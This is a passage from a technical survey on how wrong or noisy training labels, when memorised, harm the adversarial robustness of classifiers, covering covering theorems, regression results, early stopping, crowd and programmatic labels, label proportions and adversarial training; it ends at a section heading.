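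The size of the basins depends on the learning method. Belkin and colleagues compare two methods on a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, with a wrong label at one corner and correct labels at the others. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, mislabels about $1/d$ of the simplex in $d$ dimensions. A method that blends the corner labels linearly mislabels only about $1/2^d$. In ten dimensions, that is 10% against 0.1%, although both methods fit the same wrong label.

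The theorem doesn't specify how many examples are enough, so it can't show whether the effect matters for data sets of realistic size.

### How many examples are enough

Sanyal and colleagues put a number on it. Their Theorem 1 assumes that $k$ balls together contain a share $c_1$ of the data, that each ball contains at least $c_2/k$, and that all inputs in a ball have the same true class. Each training label is flipped independently with probability $\eta$. If the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

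$$m \ge \frac{k}{\eta\, c_2} \ln\frac{k}{\beta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every classifier that fits all the labels has a robust error of at least $c_1$. The attacker's budget is the diameter of a ball, which is enough to move from any point in it to any other.

Suppose that 50 non-overlapping balls of equal weight contain 80% of the data, and that 5% of the labels are wrong. The theorem then requires about 8,600 examples for a failure probability of 5%. Each ball would contain about seven wrongly labelled examples on average, and the chance that a particular ball has none is about 0.1%. The chance that at least one of the 50 has none is therefore at most 5%. If every ball has at least one, the attacker can move every input in the balls to a wrongly labelled example of the same true class. Robust error is then at least 80%, however low clean error is.

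The assumption that each ball contains a single class is hard to check on real data, and some balls may hold very little of the data. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed both restrictions. Their Theorem 2 applies to any distribution of inputs. Let $C$ be a region that contains a share $\mu(C)$ of the data, and let $N$ be the number of balls with diameter $\epsilon$ needed to cover it. If

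$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\eta\,\mu(C)} \ln\frac{2N}{\beta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every interpolating classifier has a robust error of at least $\mu(C)/4$ at budget $\epsilon$.

With the same 50 balls covering 80% of the data, 5% noise and a 5% chance of failure, the requirement becomes

$$m \ge \frac{8 \times 50}{0.05 \times 0.8} \ln\frac{2 \times 50}{0.05} \approx 76{,}000$$

and the guaranteed robust error is 20%. The more general theorem thus needs nearly nine times as many examples for a guarantee a quarter as large. With a noise rate of 1%, it would need 380,000 examples for the same guarantee. A lower noise rate delays the effect but doesn't reduce the robust error that eventually follows.

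The factor of a quarter comes from halving twice. At least half of the data in $C$ belongs to one of the two classes, say "dog". The proof can then count only the balls whose dogs make up at least $\mu(C)/(4N)$ of all the data. There are $N$ balls, so the dogs in the skipped ones make up at most $\mu(C)/4$ of the data, and dogs making up at least $\mu(C)/4$ remain. With enough examples, every remaining ball contains a dog labelled "cat", and all the other dogs in that ball are within $\epsilon$ of it. Counting this way requires about 35,000 examples instead of 76,000, so the constants in the theorem are somewhat loose.

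### Why the theorem cannot explain MNIST

The number of balls needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with its dimension. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1 and the $\ell_\infty$ balls have sides of length 0.1, each pixel's range divides into ten intervals, so covering every possible image takes $10^{784}$ balls. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their theorem would need more than $10^{784}$ training examples for MNIST, yet wrong labels noticeably reduce the robustness of networks trained on about 50,000.

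The number of examples the proof requires can't be reduced much without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show this with inputs spread evenly over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Real digits, however, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so far fewer balls would cover them, although nobody knows how many.

In one example, all inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and belong to the same class. A model trains on 50,000 examples, 2,500 of them with the wrong label. It fits every label but predicts the correct class everywhere except at those 2,500 points, so its clean error is zero. In so many dimensions, nearly all pairs of random points are about 1.4 apart, and less than one part in $10^{48}$ of the sphere lies within a distance of 1 of any given point. An attacker who can move an input by a distance of 1 can reach a mislabelled point from less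 than one part in $10^{44}$ of the sphere. Wrong labels make this model fragile only when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension, as the theorem requires.

The same geometry may explain why some interpolating models are robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Chen, Cao and Gu that adversarially trained linear classifiers can reach nearly optimal clean and robust error when the perturbations are moderate. This result is compatible with the theorems of Sanyal and Paleka if mislabelled examples are too far from most test inputs for the attacker to reach them.

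The model on the sphere withstands a budget of 1, but it makes errors at isolated points, and an ordinary network is unlikely to learn such a function. The nearest-neighbour rule fits the same labels on the same 50,000 examples, but it makes mistakes throughout a cell around each wrong label. For a typical test input, the closest mislabelled example is only slightly farther away than the closest correctly labelled one, so moving the input by about 0.03 is usually enough to make the mislabelled example closer and cause an error.

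The difference is one of inductive bias, a learning method's preference for some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Paleka and Sanyal turn to it because their theorem has to hold for every interpolating classifier, including contrived ones. They prove that a suitable bias can amplify the effect of wrong labels, and argue that something similar happens in neural networks. This could plausibly account for the gap between $10^{784}$ and 50,000, but no theorem yet shows how large a region an ordinary deep network gets wrong around a memorised label.

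### Flipping labels in experiments

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the mechanism on a two-class toy version of MNIST. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one image of a 0 and one image of a 1. Then they flipped some of the labels and trained a small fully connected network.

The result depended on the amount of pixel noise. With very little, all the images of a class were nearly identical, so the network couldn't fit the wrong labels, and both clean and robust error stayed low. With more, the images differed enough for the network to memorise individual labels, so training error fell to zero and robust error jumped. Over a range of noise rates, clean error stayed close to zero while this happened, so the rise in robust error was almost entirely boundary error.

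This is better evidence for the mechanism than a comparison of clean and noisy labels, because both cases had wrong labels, which did harm when the network could fit them. The evidence is imperfect because the extra pixel noise also changed the inputs.

To see where the errors were, Sanyal and colleagues projected the network's internal representations onto two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Most of the adversarial examples lay close to training examples with the same true class but a wrong label. The attack had apparently moved inputs towards mislabelled examples the network had memorised, as the theorem predicts. Points that look close in two dimensions may be far apart in the full representation, so the projection supports this mechanism but can't establish it alone.

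Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to a random share of the images in the full MNIST training set, then trained a convolutional network on them. As the noise rate increased, clean error rose slowly and error under PGD rose much faster. They also show that the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets contain some wrong labels, so even a control model with no added noise has a few mistakes to memorise.

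In the CIFAR-10 results that Paleka and Sanyal discuss alongside their theorem, robust error also grows with the noise rate when networks fit the training labels. At a budget of 8/255, ordinary training on the standard labels already gives a robust accuracy of about zero, so the effect can only show at much smaller budgets. Because almost all of those standard labels are correct, wrong labels can't be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on CIFAR-10.

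The exact sizes of these effects also depend on the attack. If clean labels make networks more overconfident than noisy labels do, PGD will fail more often on models trained with clean labels and exaggerate the harm done by noise. Repeating the experiments with AutoAttack at several small perturbation budgets would show whether this happens and take fairly little compute.

### Random errors, human errors and poisoning

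In the theorems and most of the experiments, every label is equally likely to be wrong, but human annotators make mistakes mainly on unusual or ambiguous images. Paleka and Sanyal compared the two kinds of error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that human errors harmed adversarial robustness less than uniform noise did.

The covering argument suggests a reason. Suppose again that 50 equally likely balls contain the data. Uniform noise eventually puts a wrong label in every ball. But if annotators mislabel only images in five of the balls, the wrong labels expose at most 10% of the data at this budget, however many mistakes the annotators make. Paleka and Sanyal support this with a theoretical example in which the errors fall among the many rare kinds of input in a distribution's long tail, which few ordinary inputs are close to.

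Another possible reason is that people often mislabel inputs near the true boundary between two classes. These inputs are easy to attack even when every label is correct, so a wrong label adds less vulnerability. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the first.

Results with uniform noise therefore probably overstate how much robustness a model loses on a real data set with the same noise rate. But they may understate the loss of clean accuracy, because a model can learn a consistent human mistake as a rule.

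Paleka and Sanyal proved that uniform random label noise leads to nearly as much adversarial risk, their term for robust error, as the worst possible data poisoning at the same noise rate. In this form of poisoning, a malicious annotator chooses which labels to flip.

In the example with 50 balls, a poisoner needs only 50 flips, one in each ball. Random flips sometimes hit the same ball twice, so it takes about 80 of them to reach 40 of the balls and about 225 on average to reach all 50. Careful placement therefore adds little when a data set already has thousands of random errors. This result concerns only the total robust error. A poisoner who wants a model to fail on one particular kind of input can still do so with far fewer flips than random errors would take.

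### A model that cannot memorise

The harm from a wrong label depends on whether the model can represent an exception for it. Sanyal and colleagues constructed a theoretical example that compares two classes of models. Unions of intervals, which can give any answer on any stretch of a line, can represent such exceptions. Parity functions, whose answer depends on whether a sum of selected bits is even or odd, can't.

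In a simplified version, inputs lie within 0.1 of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the class depends on whether the nearest whole number is even or odd. Of 1,000 training examples, 100 have wrong labels. A union of intervals can fit all 1,000 labels by making a tiny exception at each wrong example. The exceptions take up almost no space, so clean error is almost zero. But with ten exceptions around each whole number, an attacker who can move an input by up to 0.01 can reach an exception from about 64% of inputs.

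A parity classifier rounds the input to the nearest whole number and gives the same answer for all inputs that round to that number. Its predictions therefore disagree with the 100 wrong training labels, but it has no clean error and withstands any perturbation smaller than 0.4.

| | Unions of intervals | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels reproduced | 100% | 90% |
| Clean error | About 0% | 0% |
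| Robust error, budget 0.01 | About 64% | 0% |

These two models have indistinguishable clean test accuracy, but the fragile one has higher training accuracy. The theorem by Sanyal and colleagues shows that the same thing can happen with more complex functions, and that a learner can find both kinds of classifier efficiently. Here, the right representation protects against wrong labels because it prevents the model from memorising them. How detailed the labels are may influence which representation a network learns.

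### Predicting numbers instead of classes

Two papers from 2026 study interpolation in regression, where the label is a number and almost every label contains some error. Theorists can calculate how much harm memorising these errors does, to within constant factors. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) does this for every possible interpolating method at once.

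They measure how far a prediction can be from the true value $f^*(X)$ when an attacker may move the input by up to $r$:

$$R_r(\hat f) = \mathbb{E} \sup_{\|X'-X\| \le r} \left[\hat f(X') - f^*(X)\right]^2$$

A model need not fit the labels exactly. Let $\tau$ be the largest amount by which its prediction may miss any training label. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and a true function of smoothness $s$, the lowest worst-case risk that any such model can achieve is of the order of

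$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}} + \int \mathbb{E} \max_{i:\, \|X_i-x\| \le r} \left(|\xi_i| - \tau\right)_+^2 dx$$

The first term is the unavoidable effect of the attack, the second is the usual error from limited data, and the third is the error caused by interpolation. Here $\xi_i$ is the error in label $i$, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The formula describes an attacker who moves from $x$ to the training point within reach that has the largest memorised error.

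A perturbation can reach about $nr^d$ training points, up to a constant factor. If this number is close to zero, fitting the labels adds almost no risk. Once it reaches about one, more data cannot bring the risk of a model that fits the labels closely down to zero. As the number grows further, the risk rises in proportion to $\log(nr^d)$, without limit, and eventually the model does worse than one that always predicts zero.

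Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". The same effect occurred in the square example, where doubling the data raised robust error from 80% to 96%.

They also found that, to avoid this fragility, a model has to fit loosely enough that $\tau$ is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\log n}$. This is only weakly reassuring, because the largest of $n$ normally distributed errors is also of that order. With that much leeway, a model can miss by the size of almost any error in the data, so it doesn't need to fit the errors at all.

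One of the simulations tests the mechanism in isolation. Peng and Yang fitted a local polynomial, a standard smooth estimate, to 80 noisy examples, each with a single input between -2 and 2. They then changed the estimate's value only at the 80 training points, to bring it within $\tau$ of each label. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions for one of their three test functions.

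| Method | No attack | Inputs moved by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, with a loose fit at the training points | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, with a close fit at the training points ($\tau = 0.3$) | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel method, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Smallest-norm neural network, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

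The models in the first three rows differ only at 80 isolated points. Their errors without an attack are identical, but a close fit triples the error under attack, so memorising the label errors must cause the increase. The later rows are harder to interpret because the methods also differ in other ways, and the neural network's figures varied a lot between repetitions.

More data had opposite effects on the two types of method. For another test function and a budget of 0.1, going from 80 to 300 examples lowered the local polynomial's error under attack from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-kernel method's from 1.233 to 2.246.

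Peng and Yang also trained a network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the squared error on unaltered inputs rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under attack, it more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042, but this factor is only approximate because they report an uncertainty of 1.213 for the last figure.

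The attack did less additional harm when they used all the available predictors. They attribute this to the higher dimension, which puts training points farther apart. But the extra predictors also explain more of the variation in fuel economy, which leaves smaller errors for the model to memorise. That could also have reduced the harm.

The high dimension of images limits what these results can explain about them. An attacker starts to reach training points when $r$ is of the order of $n^{-1/d}$. For 50,000 examples with 784 independent inputs, this is about 0.99, nearly the full range of a pixel. The theory also assumes that the data fill the whole space fairly evenly, so for MNIST it has the same problem as the theorem that needs $10^{784}$ examples.

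### Stopping before the network memorises errors

Networks usually learn the common pattern in their data before they memorise exceptions, so stopping training early is a simple defence. In the toy MNIST experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, the network separated the correctly labelled examples well by iteration 20 but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. It had far fewer adversarial examples at that point than at iteration 160, when it had fitted all the labels.

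Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for very wide networks. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an approximation in which a network is so wide that training barely changes its internal features. The network then behaves like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. They measure training time $t$ in continuous units, and stop at

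$$t^* = n^{\frac{d+1}{2s+d}}$$

At this point, the network's error under attack falls with more data as fast as any method's can. If training continues past $n^{1+6/d}$, the error is at least a constant times $\log(nr^d)$, provided that $nr^d$ grows with $n$. With 1,000 examples, five inputs and a smoothness of 3, and ignoring constant factors, the first time is about 43 and the second is about 4 million. The theory guarantees high error under attack only after extremely long training, though it may appear much sooner.

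Hou and colleagues also tested a kernel method designed to make overfitting harmless. It adds a very narrow spike to a smooth estimate at each training point, which lets the model fit the wrong labels with almost no effect on its average error. As more data arrive, its predictions on clean inputs approach the truth, but they proved that its error under attack grows without limit because an attacker can move inputs onto the spikes.

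In experiments on synthetic data and medical measurements from people with diabetes, error under attack first fell and then rose again as training continued. Error without an attack followed a similar curve, so the overfitting was not benign even on unaltered inputs. The cause was clearest in a network with 100,000 hidden units trained on ten examples. When training was stopped early, the network followed the true function smoothly, but the final network had sharp peaks exactly at the noisy training points.

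They tried to remove the harm afterwards with a form of randomised smoothing that discards the most extreme predictions. This kept the error stable on data with one input, but it worked poorly on the five-input synthetic data and the diabetes data. Averaging predictions over nearby inputs therefore does not seem to be a reliable substitute for not fitting the wrong labels.

Robustness may peak earlier in training than clean accuracy. For the fuel-economy network with two predictors, error under attack was lowest at epoch 20 and clean error at epoch 30. Choosing the checkpoint by clean validation accuracy could therefore mean training too long for robustness. Performance on a validation set attacked at the intended perturbation budget is a better guide, although wrong labels in that set make the measurement less precise.

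Stopping early can also prevent a network from learning examples that are correct but rare, because these take longer to learn too. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), memorising harmless unusual examples improves clean accuracy but does little for adversarial robustness. Memorising other unusual examples lowers accuracy on typical inputs. During training, a correctly labelled beagle photographed from an odd angle may be hard to distinguish from a labelling error, so a method that avoids memorising errors may also fail to learn the beagle.

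## Labels combined from several sources or inherited from a group

The theorems on memorised noise assume that each training label is wrong independently of the others. Many data sets get their labels in ways that break this assumption. A project may ask several people about each image and keep the most common answer, write rules that vote on the label, or give every patch of a photograph the photograph's tag. These procedures change both the number of wrong labels and how they are distributed across the inputs, and the distribution can matter more for robustness.

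### Majority votes

Suppose five annotators choose between two classes. Each is wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

The vote cuts the noise rate from 20% to 5.8%. With only two annotators, breaking ties at random would leave the noise rate at 20%.

Majority voting helps less when annotators tend to mislabel the same images. Suppose a quarter of the images are hard, and each annotator is wrong on 65% of these but on only 5% of the rest. Each annotator's overall error is still 20%, but a vote of five is wrong on 76% of the hard images and 19.2% of all images. Adding more annotators raises the vote's error toward 25%, which is worse than a single annotator's.

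The earlier example illustrates the effect on robustness. In it, 10,000 "dog" inputs fill a square, and the model predicts "cat" within 0.002 of each wrong label. For the shared mistakes, suppose the hard inputs fill one corner of the square, and the model predicts the more common label there except in small areas around inputs with the less common label.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Clean error | Robust error, budget 0.01 | Robust error, budget 0.03 |
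|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator, independent mistakes | 20% | 2.5% | 60% | Over 99% |
| Vote of five, independent mistakes | 5.8% | 0.7% | 23% | 84% |
| Vote of five, shared mistakes | 19.2% | 24% | 26% | 31% |

When the sources make independent mistakes, voting helps a lot against the smaller attack budget but much less against the larger one, because 580 wrong labels are still enough to put one within reach of most inputs. When the sources share mistakes, the model is wrong about a quarter of the inputs even without an attack, and an attacker can raise that error rate by only a few percentage points.

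The covering theorems apply to the first two rows, and the same guarantee requires about 3.5 times as many examples after the independent vote. The theorems don't apply to the third row, because whether a label is wrong there depends on the input.

### Crowd labels under attack

Real annotators share some of their mistakes. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), three people labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. The three sets of labels were 17% to 18% wrong, and the majority vote was 9.03% wrong. If the mistakes had been independent, the majority vote would have been at most 8.3% wrong, or about 6% if the mistakes had also been spread evenly over the other nine classes. The published percentages also imply that all three labels were the same wrong class for about 240 images, compared with about three if mistakes were independent and evenly spread.

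In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal used these voted labels and found that human errors do less harm than uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, a network that fitted the voted labels exactly was almost as robust to PGD as one trained on the original labels. The mislabelled images were also unusual, judging by how much a network's loss on them rose when they were left out of training. These results are encouraging for training on voted labels, but the experiment didn't include a network trained on a single annotator's labels, so it doesn't show how much the voting helped.

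Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Learning from Crowds*, got a worse result. They trained networks on photographs, songs and film reviews, with either the true labels or crowd labels for the same items. Their four ways of using the crowd labels included majority vote and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how often each annotator confuses each pair of classes and weights the answers accordingly. With two classes and symmetric mistakes, an annotator with error rate $p$ gets a weight of $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, so one person who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

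Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, most of the networks trained on crowd labels were far less accurate than those trained on true labels. This measures a robustness gap directly, but the attack is weak and the gap includes any difference in accuracy on clean images. That difference could be large, since the photographs had only about 2.5 labels each, from annotators who were right 69% of the time on average.

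Chen and colleagues also propose a defence, A-LFC, which alternates between attacking the training inputs, updating the network and re-estimating both the true labels and the annotators' reliability. The network's predictions on clean and attacked inputs help to estimate the labels. In 2026, Wang, Ma and colleagues, in *Misclassification-Aware Robust Learning from Multiple Human Labelers*, added a stability penalty that is larger for inputs the network probably misclassifies. These are their results on the songs:

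| Method | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| A-LFC | 53.6% | 19.8% |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 57.0% | 21.3% |

The 6.43% improvement Wang and colleagues report is relative, and amounts to 2.9 percentage points averaged over four attacks. Their table includes no model trained on the true labels and none adversarially trained on the voted labels, so we can't tell how much of A-LFC's gain comes from handling the annotators well and how much from adversarial training alone. The large drop in the last column suggests that PGD was too weak a test, unless the other attack allowed larger changes to the input.

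A vote discards information about how much the annotators disagreed. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, kept this information by collecting about 51 judgments for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and using the full distribution of answers as the training target. They fine-tuned one copy of each pretrained network on these soft labels and another on the usual hard labels.

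At a budget of 4/255, soft labels roughly halved the loss under the one-step attack. They raised accuracy in five of eight architectures, and average accuracy over all eight rose from 21% to 25%. Under PGD, accuracy fell to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft ones. Peterson and colleagues say that their labels make networks more robust, but these figures mostly show that the networks became less confident in their wrong answers. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) has the same weakness because it measures robustness by the loss under the one-step attack.

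Another option is to train on every annotator's label separately. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) found that this tended to give better clean accuracy than voting when each image had three fairly noisy annotators, and worse accuracy when it had about 50 good ones. The paper reports no results under adversarial attack. In principle, separate labels could protect against memorisation, because a network can't fit "dog", "dog" and "cat" exactly for the same image, and its best prediction is "dog" with a probability of two thirds.

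In this literature, "adversarial" can describe annotators rather than changes to inputs. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, uses "adversaries" for annotators who give wrong answers on purpose. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) includes a test with "adversarial annotators", which randomises the labels of up to half the annotators. Models of annotator reliability gained more over majority vote as the number of bad annotators grew, but the test did not alter the inputs.

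### Rules that vote on labels

In programmatic labelling, people write rules, called labelling functions, that each assign a label to an example or abstain. A rule for film reviews might assign the label "positive" whenever the word "great" appears. Systems such as Snorkel estimate how reliable the rules are from where they agree and disagree, then produce a probability for each label. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) points out that rules may have more systematic biases and correlations than human annotators.

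Correlated rules can make the combined label far too confident. If a rule is right 70% of the time, its vote gives odds of 7 to 3. Counting that rule five times as if the votes were independent raises the odds to the fifth power, which gives a confidence of 98.6% when the evidence justifies only 70%. *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (2021) reports that older label models deteriorated quickly when a bad rule was duplicated, while a method that trained the label model and the classifier together was unaffected by ten copies. In a synthetic test with one perfect rule, this method matched full supervision even with 2,000 copies of a random rule.

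Arachie and Huang (2018), in *Adversarial Label Learning*, address the same problem with a minimax method. They give the example of predicting diabetes from obesity and high blood pressure, two indicators that often occur together and so may be wrong about the same patients. An expert supplies an upper bound $b_i$ on the error rate of each rule. The method then trains the classifier against the worst labels that respect all these bounds:

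$$\min_\theta \max_{\hat y \in [0,1]^n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[p_j(1-\hat y_j) + (1-p_j)\hat y_j\right]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[q_{ij}(1-\hat y_j) + (1-q_{ij})\hat y_j\right] \le b_i \quad \text{for every rule } i$$

Here $p_j$ is the classifier's probability that example $j$ is positive, $q_{ij}$ is rule $i$'s probability that it is positive, and $\hat y_j$ is the label the adversary chooses.

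Copies of a rule do no harm because the method gains information only from disagreement between rules. Suppose two rules are each wrong about at most 20 of 100 patients. If the rules are identical, the second adds nothing, and both may be wrong about the same 20 patients. If they disagree about 30 patients, exactly one of them is wrong in each of those cases. Those cases account for 30 of the 40 errors the rules may make between them, so both rules can be wrong about at most 5 of the other 70 patients.

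If the experts' bounds are correct, the minimised quantity is an upper bound on the classifier's error on the training examples. It does not bound robust error, because the adversary changes only the labels, not the inputs. Arachie and Huang make this distinction and suggest combining their method with protection against input changes.

There appears to be no published test of adversarial robustness for models trained on labelling rules. A rule's mistakes follow a pattern that the network can learn, which may be a greater danger here than memorised exceptions. For example, a model trained on the film-review rule might rely on the word "great", and an attacker could then change its answer by inserting that word. The theorems on random noise give no estimate of this risk.

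### Labels inherited from a bag

When labels exist only for whole bags, the simplest approach is to give every instance its bag's label. Suppose half of a set of street photographs are tagged "bicycle", each photograph is cut into the same number of patches, and a bicycle is visible in 10% of the patches from the tagged photographs. The other 90% of those patches get the wrong label, so 45% of all the labels are wrong.

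Random flips at this rate would leave very little signal, as 55% of bicycle patches and 45% of the others would have the label "bicycle". But inherited errors all go in one direction. Every bicycle patch has the right label, and so do the patches from untagged photographs. Among patches without a bicycle, the share with the wrong label is

$$\frac{0.45}{0.45+0.50} \approx 47\%$$

Bicycle patches therefore have the label "bicycle" 53 percentage points more often than other patches, compared with 10 points under random flips. If the background looks the same in tagged and untagged photographs, an ideal model would output 1 for bicycle patches and 0.47 for all others, and a threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly. If 60% of the photographs were tagged instead of half, the output for the other patches would rise to 0.57, and the model would classify every patch as a bicycle.

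The errors should make a model more vulnerable to false alarms than to missed bicycles, because only background patches are mislabelled. A network that memorises these labels will have many wrong "bicycle" regions among the background patches, so an attacker can easily cause false alarms. Even without memorisation, the normal output for background is uncomfortably close to the threshold of 0.5. Choosing the threshold with a few hundred correctly labelled patches would probably improve accuracy and reduce false alarms under attack.

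This is an inference from the pattern of errors. Sanyal and Paleka's theorems don't establish it, because they require mistakes to occur independently in both classes, whereas here all the background patches in a photograph get the wrong label together. If patches from the same photograph look alike, 10,000 patches from 100 photographs may contain only about 50 clusters of errors instead of 4,500 scattered errors. The inference also assumes that the network trains on individual patches, since a model that pools them into one prediction per photograph doesn't have to fit the inherited labels.

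The assumption about backgrounds can fail too. If bicycles usually appear on roads, road patches will have the label "bicycle" more often than sky patches do. The network may then learn to predict "bicycle" from the road alone, which causes errors even on images that no one has attacked.

### Learning from class proportions

Sometimes a bag's label is the share of its instances in each class. Particle physicists are interested in such labels because they can often predict what fraction of a set of collisions contains a certain process, but not which collisions do. Cohen, Freytsis and Ostdiek (2017), in *(Machine) Learning to Do More with Less*, trained networks on two mixed sets, labeling each collision with its set's fraction.

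In their toy problem, 40% of the first set and 70% of the second were signal. They compared this network with a fully supervised one of the same design by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a network ranks a random signal event above a random background event. The AUC was 0.973 with fractions and 0.977 with full labels. But at a strict threshold that kept 40% of the signal, the network trained on fractions let through 0.1% to 0.2% of the background, while the fully supervised network let through 0.04%.

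They then gave the second set false fractions between 0 and 1. This made almost no difference unless both sets had the same label, in which case the network could learn nothing. The reason is that a network trained with cross-entropy learns the average label of similar events. If the sets are the same size and have labels $f_A$ and $f_B$, the ideal output is

$$g(x) = f_A + (f_B - f_A)\Pr(B \mid x)$$

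where $\Pr(B \mid x)$ is the probability that event $x$ came from the second set. With the correct labels, the output is 0.59 for pure signal and 0.50 for pure background. If the second label is 0.2 instead of 0.7, the outputs become 0.27 and 0.33. The order has reversed, but the network separates the classes just as well once someone chooses a suitable threshold. Choosing it requires some reliable labels.

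For a more realistic test, Cohen and colleagues simulated a search for gluinos, hypothetical heavy particles, and corrupted the training labels in two ways. When they relabelled a random 15% of the signal as background, the fully supervised network's AUC hardly changed, but it found less of the signal at low false-positive rates. Swapping the labels of the most signal-like 10% of background events and the most background-like 15% of signal events lowered the fully supervised network's AUC by 4.1%. The weakly supervised network hardly changed in either test, because the mistakes affected only the fractions it was given as labels. After the swap, these were 42% and 81%, while the true fractions were 59% and 75%.

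This result shows robustness to wrong training labels, but it is not evidence about adversarial perturbations because the test events were unaltered. For an ideal network, a false fraction shouldn't affect adversarial robustness either, since it only rescales the output and the same perturbations push an event across the corresponding threshold. This comparison is only between true and false fractions, so it remains open whether a network trained on fractions is more vulnerable to such perturbations than one trained on individual labels.

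No published work appears to measure that gap, although research on label proportions continues, for example in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (2026). The closest method, LLPVAT, adds virtual adversarial training to the loss on proportions (*Learning from Label Proportions with Consistency Regularization*, 2019). That stability penalty might well improve robustness. A fair test would train the same network with the same penalty on individual labels, then attack both that model and the LLPVAT model with AutoAttack.

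## Adversarial training with wrong, partial or complementary labels

Adversarial training uses each label twice, first to choose the direction in which the attack perturbs the input and then as the target output when updating the model. A wrong or imprecise label can degrade both the attack and the update.

Suppose a photograph of a cat is wrongly labelled "dog", and the model already recognises cats. PGD changes the photograph to raise the loss for "dog", which makes the model more confident that it shows a cat. The update then trains the model to classify this changed photograph as a dog, contradicting what it learns from correctly labelled cats. The attack also does not test the boundary between the two classes, because it moves the photograph away from that boundary.

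TRADES is less exposed to wrong labels because its attack doesn't use labels, so they affect training only through the ordinary loss on the clean input.

### Wrong labels in the attack or in the update

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NoiLIn*, tested the two uses of labels separately by flipping labels at random in one use at a time. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and evaluated it with AutoAttack. When they flipped between 5% and 50% of the labels in the attack alone, clean accuracy rose with the noise rate and robust accuracy fell. They explain that an attack based on a wrong label changes the image little, so the model in effect trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

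Flipping labels only in the update, by contrast, made models more robust late in training than one trained with correct labels. Their final robust accuracy rose with the noise rate up to 30%, the highest rate shown. Higher rates made training unstable.

Zhang and colleagues drew new label flips for every batch, so each photograph had its correct label most of the time. With ten classes and 30% of labels flipped, the average target for a dog photograph is 70% "dog" and about 3.3% for each other class, which amounts to a softened label. But an annotator's mistake is the same in every epoch, and the network can memorise it. Their result therefore doesn't mean that a badly labelled data set is good for adversarial training.

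### Labels that adversarial training doesn't fit

Sanyal and colleagues tested fixed label errors by giving random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set. An ordinarily trained network reproduced every training label. An adversarially trained network, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, predicted a different label for 997 training examples, 994 of which had randomised labels. Ignoring label errors is useful because memorising them creates misclassified regions that an attacker can reach with small input changes.

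The result is less impressive as a defence against wrong labels in general. If the experiment used all 60,000 training images, about 9,000 had random labels, and about 8,100 of those labels were wrong. Nearly all the labels that the adversarially trained network did not reproduce were wrong, but on these figures it still reproduced nearly 90% of the wrong labels.

In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attribute the resistance to smoothing. To fit a cat image labelled "dog", adversarial training has to make the model answer "dog" throughout the region around that image, while correctly labelled cats nearby push the model towards "cat". In a two-class toy problem, the wrong regions around mislabelled points shrank as the training attack went from one step to four, and then disappeared.

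Smoothing depends on images being close together. Two handwritten digits nearly always differ by more than 0.6 in at least one pixel, so at a budget of 0.3 the regions of allowed changes around them don't overlap. A large network can therefore fit conflicting labels for both, which may be why so many wrong labels survived in the MNIST test.

Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 20% or 40% of labels flipped. In ordinary training, the network began to fit the wrong labels quickly after epoch 60 and fitted them as well as the correct ones by epoch 100. In adversarial training, it still fitted the correct labels much better than the wrong ones. Accuracy on clean test images also fell late in ordinary training but hardly fell in adversarial training. These are all clean accuracies, so they don't show how much the wrong labels reduced robust accuracy.

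### The loss of rare examples

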